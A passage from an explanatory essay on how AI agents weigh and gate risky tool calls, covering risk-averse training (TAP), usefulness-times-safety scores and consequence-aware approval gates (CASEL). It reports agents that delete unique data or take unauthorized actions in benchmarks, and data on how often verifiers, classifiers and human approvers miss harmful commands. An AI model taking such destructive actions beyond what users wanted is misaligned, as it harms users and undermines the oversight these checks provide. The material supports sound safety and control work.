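Their remedy is to set a separate limit for each type of field. With a 1% limit on wrong target fields, the actual rate stayed between 0% and 0.3% across six models. But their method cannot certify a limit below 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of examples of that type, so a 1% limit requires at least 99 examples. They had between 0 and 22 examples of credentials such as passwords, so they had to pool credentials with other high-risk fields.

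A developer can also limit the average harm instead of the error rate, because the finite-sample rule works for any loss on a scale from 0 to 1. But converting losses to that scale means dividing them by the largest possible loss. If a deletion can lose up to 1,600, the 5.1-point margin at n = 1,000 becomes 82, eight times the benefit of a correct deletion. Reducing the margin to 10 would take about 68,000 accepted deletions with known outcomes.

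### Certainty equivalents and TAP

Expected utility theory can itself express an aversion to rare disasters by letting the disutility of a loss grow faster than its size. *TAP* (Dong, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to train agents. TAP stands for tail-aware post-training, where the tail is the rare worst outcomes.

Their measure is the certainty equivalent, the guaranteed reward that a user would value as much as an uncertain one. They assume that the user's utility from a reward r is −e^(−κr), where κ is the user's risk aversion. The certainty equivalent is then

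−(1/κ) ln E[e^(−κr)],

where E is the average over outcomes. As κ approaches 0, this becomes the ordinary average, and as κ grows it approaches the worst outcome.

In their worked example, an agent can act directly or check first. Acting directly has a 10% chance of doing harm worth 1.5, while checking always costs 0.3 and removes the danger. The average cost of acting directly is 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15, so on average it is better than checking by 0.15. For a user with κ = 2, the risk is as bad as a certain cost of

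½ ln(0.9 + 0.1e³) = 0.534.

This user is better off checking, by 0.534 − 0.3 = 0.234. The risk premium is 0.534 − 0.15 = 0.384, where 0.15 is the average loss. The user switches from acting to checking when κ is about 1.

Compared with checking first, acting directly gains u = 0.3 if it succeeds and loses L = 1.2 if it causes harm. The ordinary threshold for acting is a 0.3/1.5 = 20% risk of harm, so a 10% risk is acceptable. With risk aversion κ = 2, the threshold falls to (e^0.6 − 1)/(e³ − 1), or 4.3%, which is what the ordinary threshold would be if L were 22 times u instead of 4 times. If L rises to 2.7, so that u + L doubles to 3, the ordinary threshold halves to 10%, but the risk-averse one drops to 0.2%. This kind of risk aversion is equivalent to giving harm more weight, with the largest increase for large harms.

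TAP modifies GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method. GRPO has the model attempt the same request many times and makes the behaviour in above-average attempts more likely. TAP gives the worst attempts exponentially more weight. Suppose the model attempts the task above ten times. It acts directly and succeeds in six attempts, acts directly and does harm in one, and checks first in three. GRPO then makes acting directly more likely, with a total push of +0.41, while TAP makes it less likely, with a total push of −2.87. The pushes for checking are equal and opposite.

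Dong and colleagues tested this on harmless requests with a rare hidden hazard. One request was to delete three old pricing tables, which in 10% of episodes contain 1,126 prices that exist nowhere else. The table below gives the percentage of hazardous episodes in which the agent did harm. SafeTask is their own benchmark, and CAPE-Bench tests whether agents take unauthorized actions.

| Benchmark and model | Before training | GRPO | TAP |
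|---|---|---|---|
| SafeTask, Qwen3-8B | 91.6 | 99.7 | 66.5 |
| SafeTask, OLMo-3-7B | 84.8 | 99.3 | 81.6 |
| SafeTask, Gemma-3-4B | 78.9 | 99.0 | 56.9 |
| CAPE-Bench, Qwen3-8B | 31.2 | 86.3 | 0.0 |
| CAPE-Bench, OLMo-3-7B | 34.4 | 86.1 | 27.9 |
| CAPE-Bench, Gemma-3-4B | 50.6 | 98.6 | 25.4 |

The TAP agents did not become safer by refusing to work. On SafeTask, they completed 94% to 99% of the tasks without a hazard, at most five percentage points below GRPO agents. But the safety gain varies a lot. For OLMo-3-7B on SafeTask, telling the untrained model to check first did slightly better than TAP, with harm at 80.0%. All but one of the TAP results come from a single training run.

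TAP also doesn't guarantee a limit on the rate of harm. Hazards occur in about 12% of SafeTask episodes, so Qwen3-8B still causes harm in roughly 8% of all episodes after TAP training, which would exceed a 5% limit.

GRPO's poor results are partly due to the design of the tests. Dong and colleagues kept a SafeTask task only if acting directly earned more on average than the best safe approach, so the rewards favoured acting directly and GRPO agents learned to do that. When Dong and colleagues multiplied the penalties for harm by eight, GRPO agents still did harm in 94% to 96% of hazardous SafeTask episodes. GRPO divides rewards by their spread within each group of attempts, which largely cancels a bigger penalty. Dong and colleagues accept that with unscaled rewards, a larger penalty could favour checking. Their experiment is therefore stronger evidence against GRPO's scaling than against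 penalising harm more heavily.

They also tried GRPO with a limit on the harm rate, where the penalty grows as long as the agent exceeds the limit. On SafeTask, the harm rate remained between 97% and 99%.

TAP also rescales rewards, which weakens the case that it represents the user. A fixed κ then applies to the spread of rewards within each group of attempts rather than to the severity of the harm. If the attempts differ only by a few extra tool calls, TAP applies the same aversion to the worst of them as it would to a deleted database.

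### When the average is the right guide

Averaging works best when an agent makes many small, independent decisions. Suppose it must choose between acting directly and checking on a thousand separate occasions. Acting directly every time leads to a total loss of about 150, and the total will rarely differ from that by more than 30. Checking every time leads to a loss of exactly 300. A user with κ = 2 would still check every time, because with this utility function the certainty equivalents of independent risks add up. Few people would knowingly accept a loss of 300 to avoid one that is almost certain to be under 200.

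The sacrifice can be large. Dong and colleagues used historical investment returns to test both methods, letting them choose between US shares, one-month Treasury bills and cash. GRPO settled on shares, which returned an average of 12.2% a year, and TAP settled on Treasury bills, which returned 3.3%.

The argument for averaging fails when later gains cannot make up for a loss, as when a company loses its only customer database. It also fails when errors share a cause. If the agent misunderstands "old" the same way in a thousand deletion requests, the user faces one very large risk instead of a thousand small ones, and checking is much easier to justify.

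An error limit makes most sense when mistakes are similar in size and an outside standard exists, such as the error rate of the staff who previously did the job. An auditor can then check the agent's record without agreeing with the company about L. But the limit depends on neither L nor u, so an urgent repair and a minor convenience have to meet the same standard.

If a developer can quantify harm, L can already include an extra allowance for disasters. Adding TAP's weighting to such an L would count the aversion to disasters twice, much as Elkan warned against counting a missed gain twice.

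## Multiplying usefulness by safety

An agent that can either delete old customer records or archive them has to compare the two tools as well as decide whether to run one. A simple method is to give each tool the product score

usefulness × (1 − risk)

and pick the tool with the highest score. The rule needs no estimate of L, and a tool scores 0 if it is useless or certain to go wrong. But the score equals expected utility only under narrow conditions, and it can favour a tool that does far more harm than good.

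### Where agents use product scores

Published rules for choosing software tools rarely take this exact form. The closest match is a planner for robot arms, which Leanza, Moroncelli and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptBot*, built to avoid dangerous or fragile objects. It chooses an action in three steps:

1. A language model answers the same question five times, naming one action each time. An action's first score is the share of answers that name it.
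2. The system multiplies several measures of whether the action is feasible and safe. They include its confidence that it has detected the right object, whether the object fits the gripper, and 1 minus a penalty for danger or fragility.
3. It multiplies the results of the first two steps and picks the action with the highest total.

Suppose a parent asks the robot to give a child some scissors. Four of five answers choose ordinary scissors and one chooses safety scissors, so their usefulness scores are 0.8 and 0.2. The two otherwise differ only in the danger penalty, which is 0 for safety scissors. The robot picks the safety scissors only if the penalty for ordinary scissors exceeds 0.75, because the two options tie at that penalty (0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2). If all five answers choose ordinary scissors, the safety scissors score 0, and no penalty below 1 can change the choice.

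On eight tasks that tested awareness of risk, ConceptBot produced a correct plan in 76% of trials, compared with 15% for SayCan, an earlier planner from Google with no danger penalty. The penalty explains at most part of this difference, because ConceptBot also gives its language model facts about each object from a public database of common-sense knowledge. Without those facts, its success rate fell to 58%.

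OpenAI multiplies helpfulness by safety to train models rather than to select tools. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), one model grades each answer's helpfulness from 0 to 1, and another grades its compliance with the safety policy on the same scale. The reward is the product of the two grades. OpenAI used this method for GPT-5.

Some systems that assign tasks to agents use a product as one term in a larger score. *DART* (2026) takes a weighted sum of an agent's match to the task and the product of match and trust, then subtracts a penalty for workload. Because match also counts by itself, an agent with zero trust can still outscore a trusted one. If both weights are 0.4 and neither agent has any workload, an agent with zero trust and a perfect match scores 0.4, while a fully trusted agent with a match of 0.45 scores 0.36.

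Adding or subtracting is more common than multiplying. *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) subtracts a weighted risk estimate from a tool's relevance. *Utility-Guided Agent Orchestration for Efficient LLM Tool Use* (2026) scores an action as its expected gain minus weighted penalties for cost, uncertainty and repetition. *You Live More Than Once* (2026) describes an agent that chooses among stored skills by adding a weighted trust score to several measures of relevance.

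When scores are added, high scores on some measures can make up for a zero on another, which helps explain the appeal of multiplying them. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) proposes a trust score that is a weighted sum, with weights of 0.3 for a skill's publisher, 0.3 for its behaviour, 0.2 for its standing with users and 0.2 for its security record. A skill with a history of security incidents can get 0 for its record and still score 0.8 overall, whereas multiplying the four scores would give it 0.

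### What the product leaves out

The most natural reading of "risk" is p, the probability that the call is wrong. The product score is then u(1 − p), which omits the expected loss, pL. If the call has any chance of error, the score equals expected utility only when L = 0, meaning a wrong call does no harm beyond the lost benefit.

A developer can keep the form of a product by correcting the risk term. Taking u outside the brackets gives

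(1 − p)u − pL = u[1 − p(1 + L/u)].

The corrected risk is therefore p(1 + L/u), or p divided by the threshold u/(u + L). It equals 1 when p is at the threshold and exceeds 1 when the agent should not act alone. For the deletion, with u = 10, L = 400 and p = 0.05, the corrected risk is 0.05 × 41 = 2.05, so the chance of error is about twice the maximum the agent should accept. The score is 10 × (1 − 2.05) = −10.5, which is the expected utility calculated earlier.

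A developer who expects every risk to lie between 0 and 1 may clip this figure to 1. The deletion then scores 0 instead of −10.5 and ties with abstaining, so an agent that breaks ties at random would delete the records half the time. If abstaining is not a listed option, a negative score is the only sign that no tool should run, and clipping removes it.

Clipping does more damage when doing nothing also causes a loss. If keeping the records is worth −5 to the company, the agent should still prefer abstaining to a deletion worth −10.5. With clipping, the deletion appears to be worth 0, so the agent chooses it.

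The corrected risk also depends on how much success at the task is worth. A deletion with the same 5% chance of losing 400 has a corrected risk of 0.07 if success is worth 1,000 instead of 10. So nobody can label a tool with its corrected risk in advance without knowing how much each request matters.

### Deleting or archiving the records

Suppose archiving the old records has a benefit of 8, slightly less than the benefit of deleting them, because the copies still take up storage. If the agent archives the wrong records, staff can restore them, so the loss is only 10. The chance of error is 5% for either tool because both depend on what the user meant by "old".

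| | Deleting | Archiving |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of a correct call (u) | 10 | 8 |
| Chance of error (p) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Loss from a wrong call (L) | 400 | 10 |
| Product score, u(1 − p) | 9.5 | 7.6 |
| Corrected risk, p(1 + L/u) | 2.05 | 0.11 |
| Expected utility | −10.5 | 7.1 |

Deleting has the higher product score, but archiving has a much higher expected utility. Because both tools have the same chance of error, multiplying their usefulness by 0.95 doesn't change their order, and the agent picks the more useful one. Equal chances of error are probably common, since an agent that misunderstands a request is likely to misuse any tool it picks.

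If the chance of error rose for deletion alone, deletion would keep the higher product score until that chance reached 24%, when its expected utility would be −88.4. Deletion has the higher expected utility only when the agent is very sure what "old" means. If p is the same for both tools, deleting is worth 10 − 410p and archiving 8 − 18p, so deleting is better only if p is below about 0.5%.

"Risk" could also mean severity, scaled so that the largest loss counts as 1. Dividing each loss by 400 gives deletion a risk of 1 and archiving a risk of 0.025. Deletion then scores 0 and archiving 7.8, which is the right order when p is 5%. But deletion scores 0 at every error probability. If the agent confirmed the meaning of "old" and checked every record, it might reduce the chance of a wrong deletion to 0.0001. Deletion would then have an expected utility of 9.96, more than archiving could ever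 achieve, but would still score 0.

Scaling to the largest loss also makes the ranking depend on unrelated tools. Suppose the company adds a payment tool that could lose 4,000. The risk of deletion falls from 1 to 0.1, and its score rises to 9.0. Archiving scores 7.98, so the agent now prefers to delete the records, although neither action has changed.

Using the expected loss as the risk, again divided by 400, doesn't solve the problem. Deletion has a risk of 20/400 = 0.05 and scores 9.5, against 7.99 for archiving. In general, dividing by a maximum loss M gives

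u(1 − pL/M) = u − (u/M)pL,

so each unit of expected loss counts as only u/M units. For deletion that is one-fortieth of its true size.

### Cut-offs, zero points and rating scales

Product scores have the same trouble when an agent uses them to decide whether to act at all. A call is worth running when p is below u/(u + L), which is the same as requiring

u(1 − p) > uL/(u + L).

The right cut-off is therefore 9.76 for deletion and 4.44 for archiving. If the developer uses 4.44 for both, the agent will run deletions with up to a 56% chance of error. If the developer uses 9.76 for both, it will never archive anything, because archiving cannot score more than 8.

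A fixed cut-off on confidence fails for the same reason, so Subramani and colleagues required more confidence as L rose. *Trust-Gated Capability Control* (2026) describes a system that multiplies trust scores across several layers but sets a separate threshold for each capability, such as a tool call or permission to write data. The system rechecks the thresholds at every step, so an agent loses a capability when its trust falls below that capability's threshold. Someone still has to choose each threshold with u and L in mind.

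Multiplying usefulness by safety also requires a usefulness scale with a meaningful zero. Suppose a script that corrects many records at once has a usefulness rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4 and a risk of 0.4. A form that corrects one record at a time has a rating of 1 and no risk. The script scores higher, 1.2 to 1.0. If the scale runs from 1 to 5 instead, the ratings become 3 and 2, and the form scores higher, 2.0 to 1.8. Expected utility does not have this problem, because adding the same amount to the value of every outcome raises every option's expected utility equally.

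Similarity scores, which many systems use to match tools with requests, often lack such a zero. When Leanza and colleagues looked for facts about apples related to the word "hungry", the similarity was 0.81 for "eating" and 0.74 for "adam eve", a barely relevant result. ConceptBot uses these scores only to filter facts. But if an agent used them as usefulness in a product score, a 9% risk would be enough to rank the good match below the poor one.

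Multiplication is harder to defend for ordinal ratings, which give the order of levels but not the distances between them. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes a risk score for AI agents at financial institutions. The product of an impact rating from 1 to 10 and an autonomy rating from 1 to 5 makes up 60% of the score, and a measure of the agent's tools makes up the other 40%. Agents that reach 75% of the maximum score go into Tier 1, which requires the most testing.

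The simulated inventory includes a capital reporter, with an impact of 10, autonomy of 4 and total score of 29.0, and a portfolio risk aggregator, with an impact of 9, autonomy of 5 and total score of 31.8. Both are in Tier 1. The impact scale only ranks levels by severity, without measuring the gaps between them, so the top level could just as well be numbered 12 instead of 10. The capital reporter would then score 33.8 and overtake the aggregator. The Tier 1 cut-off would also rise from 28.5 to 33, moving the aggregator to Tier 2, where developers need 200 sample runs instead of 500 to set its monitoring baseline.

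The two ratings also overlap. An impact of 10 describes an agent that can write directly to a trading or credit system with no human confirmation, so the impact rating partly measures autonomy. The score does improve on simple addition by capping the contribution from tools. The cap keeps a read-only indexer with 60 harmless tools in the lowest tier, when an uncapped sum would put it near the top.

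In 2008, Louis Anthony Cox made a broader case against risk matrices, the grids on which organisations plot likelihood against severity. He showed that they can rate a smaller risk above a larger one, and that they can do worse than chance when more severe events are less frequent, as is true of many tool risks.

A table of ratings can contain the same hidden assumptions without any multiplication. The rubric in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) gives 1 point both to tool calls that are likely to cause mild harm and to calls that could possibly cause severe harm. If mild harm is assigned a loss of 10 and severe harm a loss of 400, the expected losses are equal only if "likely" means 40 times as probable as "possibly", for example 80% and 2%.

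Adding ordinal ratings is also unsafe, because the numbers chosen can change which plan ranks as safer. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) assigns tools a penalty of 1 for medium risk and 4 for high risk, and argues that the exact value of 4 is unimportant as long as the order is right and the gap is large. But if an agent adds up the penalties in a plan, one irreversible action has a lower total penalty than five reversible ones. If the high-risk penalty were 6, the irreversible action would have the higher total.

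### When multiplying is justified

Multiplying is correct when both factors are probabilities of success and failing does no extra harm. SayCan is the best-known example. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) introduced it to stop a language model from proposing steps that a robot could not carry out, such as vacuuming up a spilled drink when there is no vacuum cleaner in the room.

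The language model estimates the probability that each of the robot's skills is a useful next step. A second model estimates the probability that the robot can complete each skill in its current surroundings. The robot multiplies the two probabilities, performs the skill with the highest product and repeats this until it chooses "done". Adding the second estimate nearly doubled performance on 101 tasks with real robots.

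Ahn and colleagues state the assumption behind the product, that a failed skill makes no progress (L = 0 in the notation used here). This is reasonable if the gripper misses a sponge, but a robot that drops a glass has made things worse.

Independent probabilities also multiply along a chain of agents. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) gives the example of a contract review in which one agent asks a second for help and the second asks a third. If each is right 85% of the time, the final answer is right about 61% of the time. The paper warns that agents' failures can be correlated. Without independence, the chance that all three are right could range from 55%, if their errors never coincide, to 85%, if they always do.

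The product gives a value for 1 − p, the probability of failure, but the expected loss, (1 − p)L, must still be subtracted. If the final answer triggers a call that gains u = 10 when it succeeds and loses L = 10 when it fails, a chance of success of about 61% gives an expected utility of about 2.3. If L is 400, the expected utility is about −148.

Ignoring how errors build up can be just as misleading. *SafeToolBench* (2025) adds several ratings to score the risk of each tool call, then uses the highest score in a plan as the risk of the whole plan. Ten equally risky calls therefore get the same score as one. If each call has an independent 5% chance of error, the chance of at least one error in ten calls is about 40%.

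Multiplying several warning signs can also exaggerate a single fault. *Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks* (Sharma, Uttam and Kumar, 2026) considers a faulty update to a tool that recommends settings for mobile networks. The tool might lose 18 trust points for straying from approved settings and 10 for harming network performance. The paper's trust score normally adds penalties, but it counts only the larger one if both come from the same action on the same equipment within about a minute. A score that multiplies factors needs a similar safeguard, because a fault that lowers two factors from 1 to 0.8 reduces the score to 0.64 rather than 0.8.

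When failure wastes only the effort of trying, that effort can be subtracted from the product. If an action gains g when it succeeds and takes effort c either way, its expected utility is (1 − p)g − c. The planner in *From Assumptions to Actions* (2026) uses a language model to estimate similar quantities, namely how likely a scenario is, how much an action would help if the scenario is true, and how much effort the action would take.

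A more general defence comes from multi-attribute utility theory, which combines preferences about several features of an outcome into one utility. *The Optimality of Satisficing Solutions* (Hansson and Mayer, 1988) gives the example of a general who judges battle plans by the danger to equipment and civilians, among other things. The standard reference is Keeney and Raiffa's 1976 book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*.

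The theory's main condition is mutual utility independence. For usefulness and safety, it means that a person's preferences among gambles on usefulness do not depend on the level of safety, and the reverse. If x is usefulness and y is safety, each with its own utility from 0 to 1, the overall utility must then have the form

k₁x + k₂y + (1 − k₁ − k₂)xy.

Here k₁ is the utility of an outcome that is fully useful but as unsafe as possible, and k₂ is the utility of one that is fully safe but useless. In a summary that they say oversimplifies, Hansson and Mayer associate mutual utility independence with adding usefulness and safety. But adding requires the stronger condition that k₁ + k₂ = 1, which removes the xy term.

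A pure product requires both k₁ and k₂ to be 0, so a safe but useless outcome would score as badly as a useless and harmful one. In the deletion example, leaving the records alone would score as badly as losing 400 of them.

If benefits and losses add up, the actual weights for the deletion follow from the values of its outcomes. The worst outcome, harm without any benefit, is worth −400, and the best is worth 10. On a scale from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, an outcome with both the benefit and the harm is worth 10/410, or 0.024, and doing nothing is worth 400/410, or 0.976. These two values are the weights, and they add up to 1, so the formula has no product term. A deletion with a 5% chance of error is worth 0.95 on this scale, less than doing nothing, which agrees with the earlier calculation.

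A practical reason to multiply the two scores is that if either is near zero, the product is too. In OpenAI's training method, an answer that seriously violates the safety policy gets no reward, however helpful it is. A fully helpful answer with a safety grade of 0.3 gets a reward of 0.3, while a less detailed answer with grades of 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety gets 0.6. A refusal can also get a high reward if it includes an explanation and a useful alternative, so the model has a safe option with a positive reward.

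In OpenAI's controlled experiments, models trained this way were safer on requests that could have innocent or harmful purposes than models trained to either comply or refuse. Among safe answers to malicious requests, average helpfulness rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. The experiments compared two whole approaches to safety training, so they do not show that multiplying the grades works better than subtracting a penalty.

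The veto works there because the safety grade measures how bad an answer is after the model has written it. A probability of error estimated before a tool call does not give the same protection. If a call has a 1% chance of destroying a database, multiplying its usefulness by 0.99 barely lowers its score.

A system can also have a veto without multiplying scores. The overall score in *AgentAudit* (2026) is a weighted sum of ten scores out of 100, but it cannot exceed 30 if an agent scores below 30 on security, tool faithfulness or execution integrity. *AEP* (2026) describes choosing other agents for a task by first removing those below a minimum level of trust, then ranking the rest by relevance and quality of service. This is easier to interpret than a product because extra relevance can never make up for too little trust. But a single minimum, like any fixed cut-off, works poorly if some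 tasks can do much more harm than others.

A crude product may be good enough when the tools' expected losses are similar. The difference in expected utility between two tools is the difference in their product scores minus the difference in their expected losses, pL. The product therefore picks the right tool whenever the higher-scoring tool's lead exceeds its extra expected loss. Deletion leads archiving by 1.9 but has an extra expected loss of 19.5, so the product picks the wrong tool. It would usually choose correctly between two search tools whose mistakes waste only a few seconds.

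If every tool has exactly the same L, a developer can make the ranking exact by adding L to usefulness before multiplying, because

(1 − p)u − pL = (1 − p)(u + L) − L.

If L is the same for every tool, subtracting it from every score does not change their order. Abstaining has a score of L, so the agent should run the best tool only if that tool scores more than L. If L is instead a fixed multiple of u, the corrected risk is a fixed multiple of p for every tool. For example, if payments earn 2% when correct and lose the full amount when wrong, L is 50u and the corrected risk is 51p.

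### Probability times consequence

Probability × consequence is also a product score. When p is a real probability and L a real loss, pL is the expected loss, which usefulness × (1 − p) leaves out. The expected loss is 20 for deleting the records and 0.5 for archiving them.

Expected loss is a sound basis for deciding how closely to check a call, and researchers have tested a gate based on it in simulation. But an agent can't choose between tools by expected loss alone, because it leaves out their benefits. If doing nothing is harmless, it has the lowest expected loss, so an agent that only minimised pL would never archive the records, even though archiving them is worth 7.1.

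## Matching scrutiny to the consequences of a tool call

The expected loss pL is also the most that any check on a call can save. For archiving the old customer records, that is only 0.5, so a check that takes 1 unit of staff time would use twice as much as it could save. If a colleague spends that time checking the deletion instead and catches 96% of errors, the expected loss falls from 20 to 0.8 and the deletion is worth 9.5 − 0.8 − 1 = 7.7, more than archiving without a check (7.1).

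Zhang and colleagues designed CASEL (Consequence-Aware Selective Execution Layer), a gate that applies this reasoning to every call an agent proposes. So far they have tested it only in simulation.

### How CASEL chooses a check

CASEL has six options. It can run the call, send it to a verifier, try it in a sandbox (an isolated copy of the system), ask the user to clarify the request, ask a person for approval, or abstain. It chooses in five steps:

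1. It estimates p by recalibrating a raw confidence score against past calls.
2. It estimates L on a scale from 0 to 1. Each tool has a fixed severity, which CASEL multiplies by a factor for the size of the call, such as the number of records or the amount of money.
3. If the request is too ambiguous, it asks the user. If the agent's information is out of date, it has the agent read the data again.
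4. Otherwise, it rules out the checks that don't suit the call, depending on how reversible the call is.
5. It picks the remaining option with the lowest total cost.

The cost of an option is

γpL + λk + μq.

Here γ is the share of errors the check misses, so γpL is the expected harm that remains. The check uses an amount of computation k, and q is the burden of interrupting someone. The weights λ and μ convert k and q into units of harm.

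The formula leaves out u. This doesn't affect the choice among checks if each one stops only wrong calls, because a correct call then brings the same benefit whichever check the agent uses. But abstaining leaves no expected harm and uses no computing, so the formula, taken literally, always favors it. A developer who wants to include abstention has to count the benefit it gives up, (1 − p)u, against it. The choice between running the call unchecked and abstaining then follows the basic rule. Zhang and colleagues never tested abstention, so their results only concern how to check calls.

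### Equal chances of error, different checks

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the rule with three calls that each have a 20% chance of being wrong. These could be a search, an edit the agent can undo and a bank transfer. The table gives the cost of each option, using the constants from the simulation with λ = 0.02 and μ = 0.015. The interruption cost q is 0.65 for approval and close to 0 for the automated checks.

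| Option | Errors missed (γ) | Computing (k) | Search, L = 0.1 | Edit, L = 0.4 | Transfer, L = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 100% | 0 | **0.020** | 0.080 | 0.180 |
| Verify | 42% | 1.0 | 0.028 | 0.054 | 0.096 |
| Sandbox | 15% | 1.6 | – | **0.045** | – |
| Seek approval | 4% | 2.2 | – | – | **0.061** |

CASEL runs the search, sandboxes the edit and requests approval for the transfer, whereas a gate based only on p would treat all three the same way.

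A check is better than running the call directly when (1 − γ)pL exceeds the cost of the check, so pL is enough to decide whether to use any single check. The agent needs the fuller formula to choose between checks that differ in cost and strength. With these constants, an irreversible call with L = 0.8 should run directly if p is below about 4%, go to a verifier if p is between 4% and 11%, and go to a person above that.

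### How reversibility limits the choice

The dashes in the table mark checks that CASEL rules out. A sandbox works for a reversible change or a tool that offers a trial run, but nobody can try out a real bank transfer and then discard the result. If a sandbox were possible for the transfer, it would cost 0.060, slightly less than approval. CASEL reserves approval for actions that no one can undo exactly.

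Reversibility also affects L. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) treats it as the most important criterion for automating an action, because it "converts an error into a cost". Archiving the records has a low L because it can be reversed. But Waghmare and Sufi point out that even a reversible action can do serious harm before anyone reverses or compensates for it.

An agent can sometimes make a call reversible by saving a copy first. Waghmare and Sufi allow such calls a lower risk class if the system confirms the copy before the call runs. But in recorded agent runs, only 15 of 59 additions to files met Waghmare and Sufi's conditions for a private copy.

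Another approach is to check whether a call can be undone before making it. *POLAR* (2026) looks for calls that would reverse the proposed one. It gives the most credit for an exact inverse, less for one that only compensates for the change, and none if the proposed call affects the outside world.

Labels for whole tools can be wrong in particular situations. Waghmare and Sufi's draft list rated a commit in Git, the version-control system, as exactly reversible. When they tested a commit made during an unfinished merge, the documented undo did not restore the merge. Tool makers' hints are cruder still, and differed from the draft list for 118 of 481 tools.

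Sorting tool calls into finer classes doesn't necessarily reduce interruptions. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 harmless agent runs through their gate, which would have triggered 1,904 approval requests, compared with 1,895 under a simple rule of requiring approval for every write. The gate did stop all 29 attacks they could trace to a particular action, while the simple rule stopped 18, but all 11 of the additional attacks were stopped because the gate treated web requests as a possible way to leak data.

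### The simulation

Zhang and colleagues compared CASEL with simpler gates over 20 runs with different random seeds. Each run had 120,000 test actions, divided into 6,000 trajectories of 20 actions, with each trajectory representing one task. Of these actions, 58% only read data, 28% were reversible and 14% were irreversible.

The simpler gates ranked actions by p, by L or by pL, and gave the top-ranked actions the strongest check available. All the methods in the table except "no checks" used the same amount of computing. A trajectory counts as harmful if any of its failed actions had a consequence of 0.45 or more. Mean harm adds up the consequences of all failures in a trajectory.

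| Method | Harmful trajectories | Mean harm | Trajectories without an error | Actions sent for approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 32.76% | 0.428 | 29.48% | 0% |
| Uncertainty gate (p) | 14.75% | 0.184 | 48.79% | 6.9% |
| Consequence gate (L) | 4.38% | 0.136 | 43.54% | 13.8% |
| Product gate (pL) | 5.82% | 0.120 | 46.26% | 12.6% |
| CASEL | 7.02% | 0.123 | 47.01% | 8.7% |
| CASEL, verification only | 15.53% | 0.194 | 46.56% | 0% |
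| CASEL with a risk budget | 11.82% | 0.167 | 45.82% | 4.3% |

Taking consequences into account at least halved the share of harmful trajectories. The uncertainty gate produced the most error-free trajectories of the methods in the table, but much of its checking went to errors that did little damage.

The product gate had fewer harmful trajectories than CASEL's full formula and about the same mean harm, but CASEL needed 31% fewer human approvals. The simulation allowed approval only for irreversible actions. The product gate sent about 90% of these to a person, while CASEL sent 62% because it could send the less risky ones to a verifier instead.

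Per seed, CASEL needed 4,680 fewer approvals than the product gate but had 72 more harmful trajectories, or one more for every 65 approvals avoided. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much human time the approvals take. The main comparison equalized computing but not human time, which favours the product gate. When Zhang and colleagues equalized computing and human time together, the product gate still had fewer harmful trajectories (6.22%), but its mean harm was slightly higher than CASEL's (0.126 against 0.123).

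The consequence gate also did well, although it did not use p. It had the fewest harmful trajectories because it sent nearly every irreversible action to a person. A company without a usable confidence score could therefore start by checking calls based on L alone, if it can handle the number of approvals.

That may be more feasible than the simulation suggests. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that only 0.8% of a sample of nearly a million real tool calls appeared irreversible, compared with 14% in the simulation. The 0.8% estimate comes from a model's classification of the calls, almost half of which were for software engineering.

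Restricting CASEL to verification, which removed its two strongest checks, raised the share of harmful trajectories to 15.53%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of CASEL's benefit comes from matching the check to the action's reversibility. But the test shows the value of stronger checks at least as much as the value of knowing which actions are reversible. Even verifying every action, which took about twice the computation, left 15.47% of trajectories harmful, because the simulated verifier missed 42% of errors.

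Calibration mattered less. Recalibrating the confidence scores with isotonic regression reduced their calibration error by 94.5%, but using the raw scores instead raised the share of harmful trajectories by only 1.2 percentage points. Isotonic regression largely preserves the order of the scores, so the raw scores still identified most of the same risky calls.

The methods differed more in a separate test where 10% of actions had an unclear purpose, like the request to clear "old" records. Zhang and colleagues assumed that verifiers and sandboxes could not catch the resulting errors, that approval would catch half and that asking the user would remove 95%. Under these assumptions, harmful side effects occurred in 8.4% of trajectories with CASEL, 16.4% with the product gate and 18.5% with a version of CASEL that could not detect ambiguity.

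### How well the checks work in practice

All these results depend on assumed error rates for the checks. When Zhang and colleagues halved the effectiveness of every check, 21.0% of CASEL's trajectories were harmful, compared with 24.3% for the uncertainty gate. The ranking stayed the same, but CASEL's advantage was much smaller. They also assumed that the checks never stop a correct call.

Their assumption about sandboxes looks reasonable for coding agents. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built Caper, which runs each command in a sandbox and gives a model a report of what changed. The model then keeps the changes or has the system undo them. The report can reveal dangers that aren't visible in the command. For instance, "make clean" may delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on a file in the project.

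Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 102 tasks with harmful behaviour hidden inside a tool. Harm occurred in 7.8% of them, compared with at least 35.3% for six existing systems. In matching tasks with a harmless tool, Caper blocked the command 1.0% of the time. But Caper can't undo anything that leaves the sandbox, so it turns off outgoing network access.

The assumed 42% miss rate for verifiers may be too pessimistic. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier replaces human approval. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier checks every tool call except read-only ones and edits within the project, since version control makes those edits easy to review. It missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted, and blocked 0.4% of ordinary calls.

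The assumption that approval misses only 4% of errors is much harder to defend. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and approved the agent's commands. At one point the researchers replaced the text of an approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was promoting the classifier. The testers' own projects were also not at risk, so people may reject more dangerous commands in their own work.

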